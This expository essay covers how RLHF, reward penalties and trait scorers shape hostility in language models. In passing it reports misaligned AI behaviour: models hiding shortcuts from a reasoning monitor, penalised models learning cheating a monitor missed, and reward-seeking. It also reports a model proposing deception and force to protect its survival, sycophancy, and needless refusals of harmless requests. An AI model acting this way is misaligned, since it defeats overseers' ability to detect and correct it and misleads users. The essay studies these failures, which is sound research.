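Where the reward model still disagreed with the labellers, GPT-4 usually agreed with the reward model. Much of the remaining disagreement therefore probably comes from doubtful labels, which are to be expected when workers so often had to choose between two bad answers. A reward model that matched every label would have learned these mistakes too. An agreement rate of 74 per cent is also within the range that Casper and colleagues give for agreement between labellers.

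*Alignment robustness* measures how well the scores hold up when someone rewrites the texts. Revel and colleagues found that making the tone more positive often made the reward model disagree with people more. A polite threat such as "It would be a pity if your employer saw these messages" might therefore score well for its tone despite its meaning.

The imprint averages over all prompts, so as it stands it can't reveal a reward model that penalises hostility in general but not when the user started the quarrel. Detecting this would require an extra regression term that equals one only when the reply is hostile *and* the user was insulting. Since αᵢ absorbs what the two texts share, only pairs in which one reply is hostile and the other isn't would count towards the estimate. If the scores in such pairs vary by about 1.5 points for unrelated reasons, 40 pairs give a standard error of about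 0.24, which is small enough for an imprint of two points. With four pairs the standard error is 0.75, and the true value could be anything from about 0.5 to 3.5.

A reward model can score any text, including text no labeller has seen, so researchers can write thousands of insults, add a civil and a hostile reply to each, and compare the scores. This makes a rare trait easier to look for in the reward model than in the preference data or the training run. The scores show which replies training would encourage if the policy wrote them, but not whether the policy ever writes them.

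### Working backwards from the answers

Outsiders seldom have a company's reward model. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to reconstruct one from behaviour, by looking for a reward under which the trained model's answers would score better than the alternatives. Rearranging the formula for the best policy shows why this can work. For two answers *y* and *y′* to the same prompt,

$$r(y)-r(y')=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\right]$$

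In the earlier worked example, training at β = 1 reduced a provoked model's hostile replies from 60 to 9.8 per cent and raised its civil replies from 20 to 65.9 per cent. The natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old is 1.19 for civil replies and −1.81 for hostile ones. The difference is 3, which equals the gap between their rewards.

The same behaviour would result from a gap of 1.5 points at β = 0.5. An observer who doesn't know β therefore can't tell a strong penalty on hostility from a weak one that training followed more closely. Joselowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, faced this kind of ambiguity when they applied inverse reinforcement learning to small models that RLHF had made less toxic, because several reward functions can explain the same answers. Even so, their best reconstruction predicted human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time,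 and new models trained on reconstructed rewards did about as well as the originals on toxicity tests, or better.

Toxicity was common enough in those experiments to learn from, but a civil assistant gives few hostile answers to compare, so a reward reconstructed from its ordinary conversations will probably penalise hostility everywhere. If the real reward model couldn't recognise sarcasm, or had never been trained on conversations where someone insults the assistant, the reconstruction would hide that gap.

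### Why a trait can spread without a reward

A training run can strengthen a trait even when that trait affects neither the labellers' choices nor the reward model's scores. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, argue that reinforcement learning has the same kind of side effect, and they use an equation from evolutionary biology to measure it.

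Let *s* be a trait score for each prompt and answer, and let *T* be its average over what the model writes. A training update multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor ω, above one for answers that become more common and below one for the rest. If the score of a given answer stays fixed, the new average is the old model's average of ω*s*. Since probabilities still sum to one after the update, the average of ω is one, and

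$$\Delta T=\mathbb E[\omega s]-\mathbb E[\omega]\,\mathbb E[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

A trait grows when training makes the answers that show it more probable, even if the reward function has no term for that trait.

Suppose that a model answers questions about dates and earns reward only for being right. At first, 30 per cent of its answers are curt and right, 10 per cent curt and wrong, 20 per cent polite and right, and 40 per cent polite and wrong. An update makes every right answer 1.2 times as probable and every wrong one 0.8 times as probable. Curt answers then rise from 40 per cent to 36 + 8 = 44 per cent, though nobody rewarded curtness. The change, 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.04, equals the covariance between curtness and the factor by which the update multiplies each answer's probability. If the polite answers had been right more often than the curt ones, the same reward would have made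 the model more polite.

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't explicitly target it and its covariance terms, added up over training, differ from zero. To track one through a real run, they compare neighbouring checkpoints:

1. The earlier checkpoint answers a fixed set of held-out prompts, and a scorer rates the trait in each answer.
2. Both checkpoints assign a probability to each of those same answers. The ratio of the two probabilities is ω.
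3. The covariance of ω and the scores gives the expected change in the trait.
4. Fresh answers from both checkpoints give a direct measurement to compare it with.

### A toy policy, misleading hints and internal features

The researchers' first experiment used a table of 512 prompts, each with 16 possible answers, instead of a language model. Each answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward, and a trait whose correlation with quality they could set. Over 2,000 updates, the trait rose when this correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, but a trait that no answer had at the start could not appear.

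The researchers next trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Depending on the run, the user's hint ("My guess is B") was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, or the questions had no hints. The researchers then tested the model on 512 questions, giving each question two different wrong hints in turn. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer than when it suggested another. The score is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

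After 100 updates, the models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The others followed almost none. With four options, a hint that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a guess, but one that is right half the time is a useful shortcut for a model that is bad at arithmetic. The covariance estimates were within 0.033 of the measured change.

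This side effect of a correct reward only loosely fits the idea of hitchhiking. A fox's floppy ears did nothing to make it tamer, whereas copying a correct hint produces the right answer and so earns the reward. The copying is closer to a rewarded shortcut that carried over to questions where it no longer worked. Hostility could spread in either way. It might merely accompany good answers, as curtness did in the date example, or it might help earn the reward, for instance if a threat made a simulated customer give in.

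The last experiment tracked what happens inside a model using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, few of them active at a time. Before training Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school maths problems, the researchers picked 15 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features: five that were most active when answers were right, five that were most active when answers were wrong, and five unrelated to correctness. They didn't need to know what any of these features meant.

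Over 20 updates, features associated with right answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, although accuracy kept rising afterwards. Unrelated features mostly stayed near their starting levels. The predicted and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98.

The equation is true by algebra, so this close agreement shows only that a few hundred sampled answers are enough to estimate its terms. The more informative finding is that a feature's correlation with reward *before* training was a good guide to whether the feature would increase or decrease.

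### When the scorer goes out of date

In the experiment on internal features, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the same text always produced the same reading. Developers rarely train models this way. If every layer can change, a text may get a different reading from one checkpoint to the next, and the equation gains a second term:

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb E[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

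The first term, selection, covers changes in which texts the model writes. The second, transmission, covers changes in how it represents the same text.

In a repeat of the experiment with all layers trainable, transmission accounted for about 2 per cent of the observed change in features that went with wrong answers and 55 per cent in features that went with right answers. One feature's reading fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates, because selection raised it by about 0.10 while transmission lowered it by 0.15. The first estimate of these two effects was shaky, since the model had changed so fast that 512 sampled answers carried only as much information as 6 to 12. Fresh samples confirmed that the effects had opposite signs in all three runs.

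If that feature were an anger direction, its reading could fall while the model wrote more text that would have scored as angry in the original model. Persona vectors are attractive for monitoring a training run because Chen and colleagues found that a model's shift along a vector during fine-tuning correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with the change in how strongly it showed the trait. But they have the same weakness, since a vector taken from the starting model may fit a heavily trained one less well. Soubki and colleagues recommend validating or recalibrating such scorers as training goes on. One way to do this would be to test at each checkpoint whether the readings still separate a fixed set of hostile and civil texts.

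A classifier that reads only text gives a sentence the same score at every checkpoint, so its transmission term is zero. It can still go out of date if the model's hostility changes form. If training replaces swearing with sarcasm that the classifier misses, its scores fall and the covariance accounts for the whole fall, but users are no better off. Only a person or a better judge would notice, by reading fresh samples from later checkpoints. SEDATE's neurons, which Basu and colleagues chose using hazardous requests, would need the same kind of checking.

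The errors matter more once developers act on the readings, for example by subtracting the trait score from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Cloud (2026) studied monitors that make systematic mistakes in detecting cheating. Using such a monitor to discard or penalise bad answers did not stop models from learning to cheat, and penalised models learned to cheat in ways it missed. Cloud instead confined what the model learned from flagged answers to a separate set of parameters, then deleted those parameters. The monitor played no part in the reward, so training did not reward the models for evading it. This method reduced or stopped the cheating in models of up to 8 billion parameters and kept the gains on the intended tasks.

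### Forecasting which traits will grow

The covariance method explains a change only after it has happened, because ω requires the later checkpoint. A developer would rather predict the change before the run starts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to do this, also based on population genetics. It uses two measurements of the model after supervised training: how common a behaviour is, and its selective advantage *g*, which is how many standard deviations its rewards lie above those of the alternatives.

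The simplest equation of this type adds a constant multiple of *g* to the behaviour's log odds at every batch. If the constant is 0.05 and a hostile reply starts at one in a thousand answers, an advantage of one standard deviation would bring it to half of all answers after about 138 batches, while a disadvantage of the same size would reduce it to about one in a million over the same period.

The Beam team fitted the constant to a single run and compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 runs. Their equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A misbehaviour's prevalence before reinforcement learning was informative too, but prevalence could change dramatically during the run, so a low starting rate didn't guarantee a low final one. The forecasts covered only misbehaviours that a grader had detected.

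Apollo Research's framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to separate the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues developed it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It complements the work on hitchhiking, where the covariance measures how much a trait changes but doesn't identify what about the training caused the change. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, a strategy of working out what earns reward could start out very rare and still outcompete the others if training was varied enough.

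Patience with angry customers earns reward only in tasks that involve angry customers, while doing whatever the grader will score highly earns reward in every task. As companies add more kinds of tasks, the model might come to rely mainly on the second strategy. It would then be civil wherever it expected a grader to reward civility, and nobody could predict how it would behave elsewhere.

The evidence that reinforcement learning produces such reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took models from different stages of a training run and gave them invented documents about what their grader liked and what users or other authorities liked. Models from later in the run sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model whose checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning are public,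 and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the effect may be specific to OpenAI's methods.

All of these forecasts start from a sample of answers, so they can miss rare hostility. If a model is hostile once in a thousand answers, a sample of 512 has a 60 per cent chance of containing no hostile answers. The estimated covariance is then exactly zero, whatever the true trend. Drawing the sample from conversations with abusive users would help. A model that is hostile in one such conversation in ten would give about 51 cases, enough to see a change from one checkpoint to the next. The wrong-hint experiment could be adapted for this by asking every checkpoint the same questions, once with an insult and once without, and tracking the difference.

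## Penalising aggression in the reward

Once developers can score hostility during training, the simplest way to use the score is to subtract it from the reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest this for any unwanted trait that the task reward turns out to amplify, though they didn't test it. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the new reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{aug}}(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{task}}(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

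where *s* is the trait score, from a classifier, a judge model or an internal measurement, and λ sets how much reward each point of it costs.

### What the penalty does in the worked example

Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{aug}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi^*(y)\,e^{-\lambda s(y)/\beta}$$

So the penalty multiplies the probability that RLHF would otherwise have given each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's trait score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose hostile replies score 1 and all others score 0. With λ = 3 and β = 1, the factor for hostile replies is about 0.05. The table applies this to the provoking prompt from the earlier example.

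| Reward | Hostile (%) | Blunt (%) | Civil (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 9.8 | 24.2 | 65.9 |
| With penalty; only hostile replies score | 0.54 | 26.7 | 72.7 |
| With penalty; blunt replies also score 0.5 | 0.68 | 7.5 | 91.8 |

Halving β reduced hostility by a similar amount, to 0.65 per cent, but it also cut blunt replies from 24 to 12 per cent because it doubled the effect of all the reward model's preferences. A penalty is more selective, and in the second row blunt replies become slightly more common. This selectivity depends heavily on the scorer. In the last row, the scorer gives blunt replies half a point and their share falls by more than two thirds, so a user who asks whether a business plan is any good is less likely to get a frank answer.

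A separate trait scorer can also detect hostility that the reward model misses. In the earlier example of an unfamiliar prompt, the reward model scored all replies alike, so 60 per cent of them stayed hostile whatever the value of β. A penalty of 3 reduces that share to 6.9 per cent if the trait scorer detects the hostility, but has no effect if the scorer misses it too.

Reward models have no common scale, so λ = 3 may be a heavy penalty with one and a light penalty with another. The penalty also works only on hostile answers that the model writes during training. If the model from the example wrote one reply to each of 31,000 ordinary prompts, as many as InstructGPT used, about 36 replies would be hostile, compared with about 3,000 if the prompts were provoking. The penalty will therefore probably have little effect unless the training prompts include some from abusive users.

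### Letting a limit set the penalty

A developer can set a limit on harm and have training find the λ that meets it, instead of guessing λ. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced this approach. Labellers compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness, so they never have to weigh a rude but correct answer against a polite but wrong one. The helpfulness choices train a reward model *r*, and the harmfulness choices train a separate cost model *c*. A limit on cost needs a zero point, which comparisons alone can't provide, so labellers also mark each answer as safe or unsafe.

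In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a later variant, the task is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[c(x,y)]\le d$$

where *d* is the limit. A KL penalty still holds the model near its starting point. The usual way to solve such a problem is to maximise the average of

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\big(c(x,y)-d\big)$$

which is the simple penalty again, since subtracting *d* doesn't affect which answers score best. The difference is that λ now changes during training. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls. In the worked example, a limit of 1 per cent hostile replies to the provoking prompt would take λ to about 2.4, and a limit of 0.1 per cent would take it to about 4.7.

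*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also accept images, gives the update rule:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

*J_C* is the amount by which a running average of the cost exceeds the limit, and α sets how fast λ changes. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. But the step is proportional to λ, so after a long harmless stretch has made λ tiny, the penalty would recover slowly if hostility reappeared.

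Both versions also divide the combined signal by 1 + λ, which stops a large λ from producing huge updates. At λ = 3, a point of helpfulness counts only a quarter as much as it would without the penalty, so the model gets a weaker push towards helpful answers while it learns to avoid penalised ones.

In the original experiments, three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of harmful answers from 53 to 2.5 per cent in Alpaca 7B, a small open model with little safety training. "Harmful" covered everything from insults to help with crimes, so the result is good evidence that the method controls harm in general, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction was in aggression.

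The limit applies to an average over prompts, which is a serious weakness for a trait that depends on provocation. Suppose one prompt in a hundred is provoking. Without any penalty, the model in the worked example gives hostile replies to 9.8 per cent of the provoking prompts and 0.11 per cent of the others, or 0.21 per cent overall. This already satisfies a limit of 0.25 per cent, so λ falls towards zero and the model keeps giving hostile replies to provoking prompts. The simplest remedy is a separate limit for those prompts.

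Several newer methods change the constraint or the way training enforces it. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) requires the model to meet the limit with high confidence, which guards against a model appearing to meet it because of a lucky sample. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of only its average, which makes it better suited to rare, severe cases. SafeDPO (2025) trains directly on labelled pairs, without reinforcement learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* returns to a fixed penalty, so developers don't have to adjust λ during training.

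The 2026 paper's method, LARA, does not change the model's parameters but applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. This makes λ easy to change after training, but it is only suppression, because anyone with the parameters can run the model without the adjustment and get its original behaviour.

### Scoring named faults

A developer can't tell from a general hostility score whether a reply lost points for an insult, a threat or an unwelcome fact. One alternative is to score each fault separately. In its survey of reward design, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learned reward models from rule-based rewards and from language models that act as judges. The simplest rules are text searches. Penalising every word on a list of slurs takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it also penalises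 a slur quoted in a history essay and misses condescending remarks such as "as anyone who had opened a book would know".

Rules about manner need a judge, and in Rule-Based Rewards, a method OpenAI described in 2024, the judge is a language model. The method breaks the desired behaviour into short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "the refusal is judgemental". The model estimates whether each statement is true, and the method adds a weighted sum of the results to the ordinary reward. For the user who swears about a calendar mistake, a developer might take off five points if the reply threatens the user, three if it insults them, two if it mocks them, and none if it says plainly that they are wrong. Explicitly setting no penalty for plain disagreement is a direct way to avoid the loss of frankness in the last row of the table, provided that the judge can tell disagreement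 from mockery.

OpenAI's rule-based method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The score doesn't measure whether such rules reduce insults to provoked users. Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe a more recent method, by Wang and Xiong, in which one language model writes the rules and another checks answers against them.

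Fine-grained rewards score parts of a reply separately, so that training can target the part at fault. If a reply has ten sentences and only the last is a sneer, a single low score at the end makes all ten less probable, and the algorithm needs many examples to identify the sneer as the fault. In mathematics, developers use process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In 2023 Wu and colleagues applied a similar method to toxicity. They rewarded a small model after each sentence as it completed prompts likely to draw out toxic text, and its toxicity fell further than with one score for the whole completion.

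Scoring sentences one at a time can miss aggression that depends on context. "It would be a pity if your employer saw these messages" may look harmless until the next sentence proposes an arrangement, so a scorer needs the preceding conversation and perhaps the following sentence too. Scoring every sentence by hand is also expensive, and the survey cites evidence from mathematics that automatic labels for individual steps are often worse than human ones.

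Crude faults can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Lambert gives a well-known example from 2023, in which a user asked an assistant how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a program. The model replied that it couldn't help to harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Claude 2.1 gave a similar refusal about Python processes. Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame such refusals on "too much RLHF", as people did, because the developers' guidelines for the data and the models' standing instructions also played a part. These refusals have since become less common, but a hostility rule based on individual words could bring them back, for instance when someone wants help answering an abusive letter.

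### When a lower score stops meaning less hostility

Every method so far trains the model against a measure that is only partly right. Lambert explains the danger with Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In RLHF this takes the form of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising throughout training while the quality it is meant to measure first improves and then gets worse.

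Suppose that half of the hostile replies in the worked example are open insults and half are sarcastic, and that the scorer misses all the sarcasm. Before the penalty, each kind makes up 4.9 per cent of replies. After it, open insults fall to 0.26 per cent, but sarcastic replies rise to 5.2 per cent because they take up some of the probability that the insults lost. By the scorer's measure, hostility has fallen by 95 per cent, but the actual drop is 45 per cent. Raising λ to 6 would reduce the total only from 5.4 to 5.2 per cent. If the scorer also gave blunt replies half a point, this higher penalty would almost eliminate them.

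Training could make this worse than the formula suggests. If a sharp reply earns more task reward than a patient one on some prompts, perhaps because it ends a tedious argument, a model that would have been openly rude there now gets the most reward by being rude in a way the scorer misses. Training can therefore make a rare kind of sarcasm common. Cloud's penalised models similarly learned to cheat in ways the penalty missed. A penalty on rude words might also explain why ChatGPT was so sarcastic in Tantucci and Culpeper's parking disputes, although nobody outside OpenAI knows the cause.

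Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model with errors. He lists several ways to reduce it, including ensembles of reward models, larger policies, different optimisers and a higher KL penalty. A higher KL penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves it less room to exploit the scorer but also preserves more of its original hostility. In the worked example, doubling β with λ still at 3 raises the share of hostile replies from 0.54 to 8.5 per cent.

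### Unlearning the data behind bad answers

If hostility comes from bad preference data, a developer could try to undo the effect of that data instead of adding a penalty on top of it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, developed a method for doing this after RLHF has finished:

1. The trained model answers a set of test prompts, and a reward model picks out the unsatisfactory answers. People choose the threshold.
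2. For each bad answer, the method looks for the preference pairs that made it score well. It represents the answer by the reward model's last internal vector, and each pair by the vector for the preferred answer minus the vector for the rejected one. Starting with the closest pair, it adds pairs until a weighted average of them reproduces the answer's vector, or the nearest vector that such averages can reach.
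3. It trains the reward model in reverse on these pairs, making their labels *less* probable.
4. It trains the policy with the altered reward model, but only on the prompts that had bad answers. On the others, a KL penalty holds the policy close to what it was.

Deleting the pairs and starting again would cost more, and would also lose whatever they taught the model about other prompts.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues, using 500 test prompts and two small models. They compared each model's answers with those of a version that had only supervised training. GPT-4 rated the 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers better 68.0 per cent of the time after ordinary RLHF and 78.5 per cent after the unlearning. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67.5 and 76.5 per cent. A reward model gave similar results, but the same reward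 model had picked out the bad answers, so GPT-4's ratings are better evidence. The main comparison also lacks a control model given extra training without unlearning, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training alone.

These figures measure overall preference, not aggression. More fundamentally, the method's reasoning may not hold for hostility. Liu and colleagues reason that if a model gives a bad answer, the reward model must have scored it highly. That is false in the worked example, where hostile replies have the lowest reward of all but are still common under provocation. The method would always identify some preference pairs as the cause, even though no pair made the model hostile. It should work better where labellers did reward hostility, for example by approving a polite threat.

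### Scoring text during pretraining

Hostility that comes from pretraining might be easier to prevent at that stage. Researchers tried this in 2023 and called it pretraining with human feedback. In the version that worked best, a classifier scored every sentence of the training text, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. The model learned to predict all the text, including the bad sentences, but also to associate good and bad sentences with different markers. When people used the model, it always started from the "good" marker.

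The models had only 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Ordinary pretraining gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141 on text written without a prompt, and adding the markers reduced this to 0.0011. Another language model was then used for ten rounds to search for prompts that would provoke toxic text. After all ten rounds, the model trained with markers still had a lower toxicity score than the ordinary model had after one. Adding the markers only for the last half or the last tenth of training was much less effective. The researchers suggested that it is easier to learn good behaviour from the start than to forget bad behaviour later, which agrees with Ji and colleagues' argument that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. The late training in this comparison was supervised, so the result doesn't show that the method works better than RLHF.

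A model trained this way can still produce abuse, and it tended to write toxic text when given the "bad" marker. This ability is useful for recognising abuse, but anyone who can add the marker can bring out the toxic text. Deleting the marker before release would make this harder, though someone could probably restore it with a little retraining. Scoring a whole pretraining corpus also takes far more computing than scoring the answers in an RLHF run, although developers can reuse the scores for later models. The researchers saw the method as a way to reduce how much RLHF a model needs, not as a replacement for it.

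### A penalty that changed what a model mentioned

Andresen worried that penalties teach a model to hide a trait. Google reported the closest thing to a real example in October 2026, though it concerns cheating, not aggression. During one small training run, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was wrongly applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

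During training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning would have concluded that cheating was declining. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number it failed to mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it openly mentioned fell by only about a tenth.

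Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, so it was probably the penalty on the reasoning that made the model stop mentioning cheating, and not that the model had got used to shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

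For aggression, this is an analogy and not direct evidence, mainly because shortcuts and aggression are usually rewarded differently. A model that takes a shortcut on a coding task gets the reward for solving the task, and if it stops mentioning its shortcuts, it keeps that reward and avoids the penalty. Insulting a user normally brings no reward, so a penalty on insults gives the model no reason to stay hostile in secret, and it may become less hostile. The analogy is closer when aggression is useful, for example when an agent in a simulated negotiation gets a better price by threatening the other side. If a penalty applies only to threatening words, the agent could learn to make the same threat politely.

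It also matters whether the penalty applies to the model's answers or its reasoning. Google applied its penalty to the reasoning, which developers read to find out why a model did something. A penalty on hostile answers doesn't act directly on the reasoning. But the same network produces both, so training it to keep irritation out of its answers might also make irritation rarer in its reasoning, whether or not the underlying cause had changed. Researchers could test this by training four copies of a model, with the penalty on the answer, the reasoning, both or neither, and then provoking them all in the same way.

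Cheng adds that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning when instructed to. In October 2026, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had the highest score of any model on CoTControl, a test of this ability. A model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily do so unprompted, but the ability makes civil reasoning weaker evidence that the model is civil.

### From politeness to flattery

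A penalty on hostility can also push a model towards telling people what they want to hear. Suppose a user has a date wrong and the scorer rates a plain correction half a point more hostile than agreement. With λ = 3 and β = 1, the penalty makes a correction about 4.5 times less likely relative to agreement. This can happen even if the scorer doesn't favour flattery, as long as it rates some disagreement as hostile, a mistake people often make.

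RLHF already tends in this direction. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and that larger models did this more. A year later, they examined human preference data and found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. The model congratulated one user who reported stopping their psychiatric medication. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Although this reward was not explicitly about flattery, it weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Adding a hostility penalty also changes the balance of a reward, and its side effects may be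 just as hard to predict.

In the most relevant experiments, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher at the Oxford Internet Institute trained five models, including GPT-4o, on conversations in which the researchers had rewritten the assistant's replies to sound warmer while keeping the same information. They then asked the models questions with known answers about facts, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', depending on the task. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard tests of ability stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the change.

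The researchers also trained models to be colder, which did not cause a similar rise in errors. This suggests that the warmth was responsible, not the retraining itself. However, the warm models learned by imitation, without a penalty, and a reply without insults is not necessarily sympathetic. The experiments show that a change of manner can affect accuracy, but not how much a penalty on hostility alone would reduce it. A direct test would train models with increasing values of λ and count how often each one corrects a mistaken user.

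One response is to penalise flattery too. In 2026 Shapira, Benade and Procaccia at Harvard University analysed how RLHF amplifies biases in preference data, and derived a correction that reduces the reward for unwarranted agreement. A developer could combine it with a hostility penalty, so that a reply loses reward for insulting the user or for pretending that the user is right. However, each added penalty needs a scorer, which introduces further errors.

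### Varied scorers, held-out checks and measurements kept apart

Using several scorers makes a penalty harder to exploit. If three scorers each miss half of all sarcastic insults, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one insult in eight. In practice, scorers trained on similar data will probably miss the same ones. A developer also has to decide how to combine the scores. If only one of the three scorers detects an insult and λ = 3, averaging the scores multiplies the reply's probability by 0.37 before rescaling, while using the highest score multiplies it by 0.05. But using the highest score also penalises a blunt reply whenever any scorer wrongly flags it as an attack, so penalising sarcasm more strictly also makes the model less frank.

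Developers can also hold a scorer back from training and use it only for checking, as Bai and colleagues did with a reward model trained on half of their preference data. Labellers who miss polite threats will miss them in both halves of a random split, so a check for hostility should differ in kind from the scorer in the reward. For instance, people could read whole conversations with provoked users. The check should also measure the penalty's possible side effects, such as whether the model corrects fewer mistakes, writes less convincing villains or refuses more harmless requests that contain violent words.

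Google's policy on reasoning goes further, since it protects a source of evidence from any training pressure. The same policy could apply to an anger direction inside the model. Soubki and colleagues suggest both penalising a trait score and monitoring internal traits during training. These proposals are compatible only if they use different measurements, because once an internal reading is part of the reward, the model can learn to exploit it like any other scorer.

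A measurement kept out of the reward formula can still become less reliable if developers use it to choose which models to release. Suppose a training method always produces models with hidden hostility, and a monitor detects it 90 per cent of the time. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another with small changes, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the first ten will pass, and that model will be as hostile as the rest. A developer who reports a pass should also report how many earlier models failed.

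## Rewarding good traits instead of penalising bad ones

Developers can penalise only faults they have thought of and can score. The alternative is to reward good traits, such as honesty or fairness, and hope that hostility declines along with other bad behaviour nobody targeted. Researchers who favour this approach see a model's behaviours as parts of one character, and expect that strengthening some parts will affect the rest.

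This effect depends on which traits earn the reward, not just on the reward's sign. If *s* is a hostility score between 0 and 1, then 1 − *s* is a civility score, and adding λ(1 − *s*) to the reward differs from subtracting λ*s* only by a constant, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Suppose instead that a developer rewards only truthfulness. The civil and hostile replies to the user with the calendar both give the right date, so they earn the same reward, and the formula for the best policy predicts no change in hostility on that prompt. If hostility falls anyway, the improvement must have spread through the parameters that all prompts share. Perhaps good behaviour can spread this way, since emergent misalignment shows that bad behaviour can.

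If behaviours form a character, a model that does well on one safety test should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, looked for this pattern in 13 OpenAI models and 33 tests of deception, cheating, flattery and other problems. The rank correlation between two tests averaged 0.107. Chance alone would give between −0.019 and 0.029, so a model's result on one test does predict its results on others, but only weakly. The average correlation fell to 0.063 after they adjusted for general ability.

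### One principle for everything

Anthropic ran an early experiment on this idea. In its method, Constitutional AI, a language model takes over the labellers' job of picking the less harmful reply, using a written list of principles called a constitution. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace the list. They were worried about faults that ordinary RLHF can miss. When they asked a model trained only for helpfulness how it would protect something essential to its survival, it suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force.

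They trained two large reward models. One was trained on comparisons about five specific faults: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having its own identity. The other, the "good for humanity" model, was trained on comparisons that followed the general principle. It was almost as good as the specialised model at preferring answers without these faults, and better than a reward model trained on human feedback at recognising conventional harm.

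Kundu and colleagues then used the good-for-humanity model as the reward in reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers, who considered toxicity as well as unethical advice, rated the resulting assistant almost as harmless as one trained with a constitution that targeted such harms. So a general principle can reduce toxic language without mentioning it. The assistant's answers also expressed less desire for power, but this is weaker evidence because a model's answers about itself are a poor guide to its behaviour.

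More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms. Kundu and colleagues also considered it a drawback to leave important ethical questions to an opaque model. With a single principle, for instance, the developer does not decide how much a sarcastic reply should count against an assistant.

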